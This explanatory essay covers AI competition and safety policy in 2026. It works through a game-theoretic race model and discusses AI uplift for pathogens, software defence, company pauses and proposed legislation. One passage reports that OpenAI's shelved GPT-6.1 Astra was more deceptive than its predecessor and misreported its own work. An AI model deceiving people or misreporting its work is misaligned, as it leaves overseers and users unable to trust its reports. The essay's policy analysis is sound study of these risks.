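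Most of the study's participants badly underestimated the pace of AI progress. They expected AI to reach the test score after 2030, but when the institute had current models tested, it found that OpenAI's o3 had apparently reached it in April 2025. But a high test score may matter less than the participants assumed. In the later trial by Hong and colleagues, models with strong written scores gave beginners no clear advantage in the laboratory.

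The third estimate will also be too low if people strip the safeguards from open-weight models or get DNA from a source that doesn't screen orders. The study is best read as evidence that informed people think the precautions are worth having, and as a rough estimate of their value if governments and companies carry them out.

### Whether AI favours attack or defence in software

Optimists about software point out that defenders can search first, have the source code and can repair a flaw for every user with one patch. *AI models are propelling rapid growth and revealing vulnerabilities*, by the journalist Jenna McLaughlin (2026), reports that many security experts are hopeful. They told her that AI is finding old mistakes that people could have found with enough work, rather than inventing new ways to attack. If so, the number of mistakes is limited, and defenders will eventually finish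 repairing them, though not smoothly. Anne Neuberger, a former White House security official who is now a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, told Reuters that AI is a more "valuable friend" to defenders than to attackers.

Pessimists reply that an attacker needs only one flaw. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws and attackers have a 10% chance of finding each one that remains. If defenders repair 90 of them, attackers still have a 65% chance of finding at least one. The chance falls to 10% only when defenders have repaired 99. Attackers also don't need to test their work as carefully as defenders do. They lose little if it breaks the victim's computer, whereas a hospital that installs a bad patch may have to cancel operations.

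That calculation assumes that attackers search independently of defenders. If both use similar models, attackers will miss most of the flaws that defenders miss. If attackers then have only a 1% chance of finding each of the ten remaining flaws, their chance of finding at least one falls from 65% to about 10%, without any further repairs. This is the best argument for giving defenders a new model first. Toner thinks that giving defenders stronger models than attackers have can work in some cases, as part of a wider programme.

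The advantage lasts until a better model appears and both sides can search the same program for new flaws. Programmers also keep adding flaws, and with AI's help they now write code faster. Software may become much safer if AI checks new code before anyone uses it, but only after a dangerous period in which people are still repairing decades of old code. Anthropic expects both the dangerous period and the safer software after it. How long the period lasts depends mostly on how quickly maintainers fix flaws and people install the patches.

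Defenders can prevent a catastrophe without fixing every flaw before attackers exploit it. They can divide a network so that one break-in doesn't expose all of it, require a second proof of identity at login, and keep backups that an intruder can't reach. These measures also work against flaws that nobody has found. A country whose power companies have taken these steps might suffer many more break-ins than today without a national blackout.

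### Why pathogens are different

Defenders can't protect people from a disease by sending out a patch, as they can with computers, because each of eight billion people needs a separate dose and some will refuse it. They also can't bring back patients who have died the way an engineer can restore a computer from a backup. The disease spreads without further help from the attacker, so one successful attack may be enough, and defenders may not know about it for weeks.

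Starting an attack is much harder in biology than in computing, though. A hacker can cheaply test an attack thousands of times on a copy of the target program. Someone making a pathogen needs materials, equipment and practical skill, may wait days for the result of each experiment, and can't test whether the pathogen would cause an epidemic without causing one. They may also infect themselves, and DNA companies and laboratory suppliers have a chance to notice them before they finish.

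AI may therefore come to favour defenders in software, where they can use it at nearly every step and try again after a failure. In biology, it could help an attacker design a pathogen while defenders still have to wait months for trials and factories. Responding quickly to attacks may therefore be enough in software. For pathogens, governments need to put more of their effort into stopping attempts, and to have masks, monitoring and spare factory capacity in place before they know which pathogen they will face.

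## Whether competing developers can hold back

A developer that holds back a model gives defenders more time but also gives rivals a chance to overtake it. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) used a simple mathematical model to work out how much safety developers would give up under this pressure.

### Two teams in a race

Each team in the model has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI. Its project ends in disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

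A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. The team doesn't mind who wins if e = 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

Suppose there are two teams, μ and e are both 1, and neither team knows how capable it or its rival is. If both choose a safety level of 0.8, each wins half the time and succeeds in 80% of those cases, so each has a 40% chance of success. If one team cuts its safety to 0.7, it wins about 60% of the time, and its chance of success rises to almost 42%. The other team has the same incentive, so both keep cutting until they reach 0.5. At that point, cutting to 0.4 would lower a team's chance of success from 25% to about 24%.

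At that point, which economists call a Nash equilibrium, neither team can gain by changing its choice alone. The chance of disaster is 50%. Both teams would do better with complete safety, since each would succeed half the time instead of a quarter of the time, but each would again be tempted to cut safety a little.

If both teams know both capabilities, the more capable one always wins, but its lead limits how much safety it can choose. Suppose it leads by 0.3. If it chose a safety level of 0.5, its rival could win with a level just below 0.2, and with e = 1 the rival would prefer that small chance of success to certain defeat. The leader therefore cuts its own safety to 0.3, where the rival could win only by abandoning all precautions, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If e = 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.6, because the rival then gains as much from the leader's success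 as from a reckless win of its own.

The table gives the chance of disaster for two and five teams when μ = 1, averaged over all the capabilities they might have.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

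Enmity and extra teams raise the risk in every row. Knowledge of capabilities also raises it compared with complete ignorance, because a team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble, as does a leader that learns its lead is narrow. But when enmity is moderate, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

A higher μ means that skill matters more and cutting corners matters less. With μ = 2, two hostile teams choose complete safety if neither knows its own or the other's capability. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if each knows both. Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams usually raise the risk but can lower it when μ is high and teams know only their own capability, because the winner is then likely to be a strong team that had no need to cut corners.

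The model can show which changes would help, but these percentages don't estimate the real risk because nobody can measure μ or e.

### Whether the winner takes everything

The race in the model ends when one team wins, but competition between AI companies has so far continued after every release. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported in November that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Anthropic, which had just gone public, was worth about $1.3 trillion according to Scripps News. A company that can prosper in second place has less reason to take risks. This is like a lower e in the model, where halving e removes the risk entirely for two teams that know nothing.

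However, the model includes only the winner's precautions. If competition continues without a final winner, a developer far behind the leader may also cause a disaster.

The race between developers may also become more like the model if AI begins to improve itself. In full recursive self-improvement, an AI system would build its successor without human involvement, and a lead of a few months might then grow until nobody could close it. Amodei thinks current systems can't do this but may be able to soon. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released with a "High" rating for speeding up AI development, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). After examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year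 earlier. The researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI, according to an Associated Press story carried by WPXI.

Safety may not always slow developers down. A commenter in *ai arms race*, a discussion of the model on the forum LessWrong, suggested that AI systems may need some kinds of safety to work in the real world at all.

### What one company's promise can achieve

The two-team example suggests that voluntary restraint can reduce risk, although critics say that if one company pauses, another simply takes the lead. Suppose one team commits itself to complete safety and the other believes it. The second team can then win while taking smaller risks, so its best safety level rises from 0.5 to about 0.82, where 1 is complete safety. It wins two-thirds of the time, and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to about 12%. The team that made the promise also does better, because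 its chance of success rises from one in four to one in three.

With five teams, a promise by one of them lowers the risk only from 80% to about 75%, because the other four still race one another. The AI industry is closer to this case, because it has several large American developers and several Chinese ones.

The promise also has to be believable, because the first team could improve its own chances by breaking it once its rival has become more careful. In February 2026, Anthropic adopted a safety policy that dropped its earlier promise to pause. Whatever its reasons, rivals now know that a company can withdraw such a promise when competition intensifies.

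### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October 2026, but announced in late September that it would not release the model. Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* reports that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, and calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off".

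OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models. Anthropic launched Sonnet 5.5 on the day of OpenAI's announcement, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost from the financial blog ZeroHedge.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November and said it beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. The release came two and a half to seven weeks later than an October launch would have. OpenAI also kept much of its investment in the shelved model, because it planned to train that model further for later versions.

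So a leading developer can miss a launch for safety reasons and stay competitive. But GPT-6.1 Astra's faults, such as misreporting its own work, would also have annoyed customers. It would be harder for a company to hold back a model that customers would love but criminals could misuse.

### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

On 30 November, Amodei described several ways in which Anthropic was holding back. Some reports conflated them. CyberScoop, for instance, treated a six-week delay in training a future model as a delay in releasing the company's latest one.

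| Measure | What Anthropic holds back | For how long | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay | The first main stage of training its next frontier model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Smaller-scale research and sales of current models |
| Release hold | General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers are good enough | Sales of current models |
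| Waiting period | Use of a new frontier model in research to make future models more capable | 14 days after training, as an experiment | Safety work, once the company has approved the model for internal use |

Anthropic also delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

Anthropic is using the pretraining delay to protect model weights from theft and improve alignment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others. It has also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Amodei said that no security incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary,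 according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up nearly half of it. Amodei thinks American developers usually lead Chinese ones by six to twelve months, and the delay would use up 12% to 23% of that lead.

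The pretraining delay is the strongest evidence of restraint among these measures, because it postpones the new capabilities. A release hold keeps a finished model from the public, but the company can still use the model to get ahead. However, the public has only Anthropic's word that it would otherwise have begun pretraining in November. Anthropic had also released two new frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, earlier that month, according to Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026).

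Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day Amodei announced the delay, so investors did not obviously punish the company for it. But the shares had been trading for less than two weeks and may have risen for other reasons.

### The Race to the Top

Amodei thinks a company can also make its rivals more careful. In what he calls the "Race to the Top", one company adopts a safety practice and gains recruits, customers or good publicity from it, so others copy it. When someone joins Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few recruits have done this, other companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

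The race model can represent this as precautions slowing a developer down less. If recruits and customers made up for half the speed lost to precautions, the effect would be the same as doubling μ from 1 to 2. For two hostile teams that know only their own capabilities, the chance of disaster would fall from 67% to 33%.

Some evidence suggests that companies copy one another. In September, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Amodei says the White House accord later that month recommended similar steps. In November, OpenAI published internal measurements of its training progress, and Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, thanked it for sharing "more than Anthropic did". But both examples followed a summer of alarming accidents, which may have influenced the companies more than Anthropic did.

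Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, which has the most influence, but its lead also makes competitors move faster. The company could therefore increase the total risk even if it is safer than they are.

### Amodei's five principles for legislation

Amodei does not rely on imitation alone. He proposes legislation based on five principles:

1. Companies would assess the risks of a frontier model before training it or deploying it internally, as well as before release.
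2. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test models and audit companies. Regulators could block training, internal deployment or release if the risk was unacceptable.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside companies with access like that of employees.
4. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future models.
5. Regulators would pace the frontier by stopping companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds until safety had improved enough.

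The fifth principle could instead limit the computing power companies use for AI research. CyberScoop reports that Amodei prefers tying progress to safety, because a company could then move faster by making its models safer. This would remove the trade-off between safety and speed in the race model.

He compares the fourth principle to a control rod, which slows a nuclear reaction. Even if AI could build its successor instantly, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait about six. Anthropic's 14-day wait would allow 26.

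Andrew Yoon of the AI safety non-profit CivAI still considers the proposed waits too short. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes him as saying that nothing in the proposal "would stop AI progress from dramatically accelerating". He has a point, because a wait limits how often companies take steps but not how large the steps are. The thresholds in the fifth principle would have to limit their size, and legislators would have to decide where to set those thresholds.

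### Incumbents and regulators

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, objects that large companies would write the rules and use them to keep out competitors that can't afford as many lawyers. Anthropic's more detailed proposal of June 2026 would reduce this problem by exempting small companies. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the proposal would cover only developers that use more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Because a company below these limits could build a dangerous model as costs fall, Anthropic suggests reviewing the limits every year and eventually basing them on capabilities.

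Le Pogam also fears that officials with the power to block a model could stop a safe one by mistake. Anthropic believes the government did much the same when it forced the recall of Fable 5 in June. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, worry that regulators would approve dangerous models, because nobody can reliably tell what a model may do. Companies could then continue as before, but with official approval.

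A regulator can err by approving a dangerous model or by blocking a safe one, and avoiding one error makes the other more likely. A catastrophe may be irreversible, which favours caution. But if tests can't distinguish safe models from dangerous ones, a regulator can avoid approving a dangerous one only by blocking nearly every model.

Westover and Sheffield's argument therefore leads towards a general halt. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill for such a halt, which would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive rules. Amodei rejects a full pause because authoritarian states might build such AI first, because he believes companies can build it safely, and because of its benefits.

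Charlie Bullock of the policy organisation LawAI agrees with much of Amodei's essay but doubts that Anthropic will act on it. He says the company has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. That draft would override some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if catastrophic harm was imminent. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had opposed overriding state laws unless the federal law was at least as strong as its own proposal. Bullock says the company seems to regard this support as a mistake, which he doesn't believe. He suggests that others test Anthropic by writing a strong bill based on Amodei's essay and asking whether the company supports it.

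### A common limit for all developers

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits they would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI better. bdnews24's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed the idea. A shared limit avoids the main weakness of a promise by one company, which is that the company can lose ground to rivals that don't stop.

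Pachocki would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next fragment of text. But developers' scores are hard to compare because they use different data, and perplexity leaves out improvements made after pretraining. thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 were similar, although the models were almost three years apart. A limit based only on perplexity would have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period, which is why Pachocki wants to combine perplexity with other measurements.

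OpenAI knew that publishing its scores would show competitors where it stood. In the race model, such openness can raise the risk when teams are hostile and lower it when they are less so. But the model doesn't include agreements, and developers who want to keep to a common limit need to know whether the others are keeping to it. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) points out that Pachocki's proposal is not yet such an agreement.

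### What would bind developers

| Measure | What it binds anyone to do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Companies must pay for harm when a court holds them responsible | In force under existing law |
| Amodei's mandatory testing | Developers would have to submit to tests, and regulators could block a model | Proposed |
| White House accord | Nothing that a court can enforce | Signed in September |
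| US–China dialogue | No limit on what either country's developers may build | Announced in September, with a hotline for reporting incidents |

Liability can make competing developers more careful because the winner has to pay for a disaster. In the two-team example, suppose neither team knows either team's capability and a disaster costs the winner half as much as success is worth. Both teams then choose a safety level of about 0.83, and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 17%. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei would keep companies liable even if they complied with the new safety rules, so passing a test would not remove their reason to be careful.

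But a company can't pay more than it has. At $10 million for each life, 130,000 deaths would cost as much as Anthropic is worth, so it could lose nothing more if more people died. Victims would also have to prove that AI caused the harm, which can be difficult even after a large theft. A court could intervene earlier by issuing an order, and Florida's attorney general has asked one to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks.

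Mandatory testing would apply before anyone was hurt, and every developer under the same law would face the same delay. In the race model, a minimum safety level of 0.9 keeps the chance of disaster at or below 10%, however many teams compete and however hostile they are. Real regulators can't measure safety so precisely, and some dangers don't appear in tests.

The White House accord is weaker. President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed it on 29 September, and it covers internal controls and outside audits. Altman says the companies agreed to establish standards and best practices for safety. They could use the accord to agree on limits like Pachocki's, but any of them can leave without a legal penalty. Amodei welcomed the accord but warned that a single company abandoning its voluntary commitments could endanger the public.

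Only the dialogue with China involves both countries. A hotline could help each government warn the other about an escaped agent or avoid mistaking an accident for an attack. It wouldn't address Trump's concern that strict American rules would let China catch up. If a 90-day wait delayed each generation of American models by the full 90 days and Chinese developers didn't have to wait, a six-month American lead would disappear in about two generations. The real loss would be smaller, because companies can do other work while they wait.

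Amodei wants to protect the lead over China by blocking exports of chips and chip-making equipment to the country, cutting off Chinese users' remote access to data centres, and preventing theft and distillation of American models. Even if these measures work, they would only gain time. They could also increase the hostility that makes a race more dangerous, and so make Chinese leaders less willing to accept common limits.

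As of early December 2026, Amodei's principles are still proposals. Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, and Hakeem Jeffries, their leader in the House, said in September that regulating AI would be a top priority. Trump has warned that strict rules could slow American progress. If he vetoed a bill, supporters would need a two-thirds majority in each house to pass it anyway.
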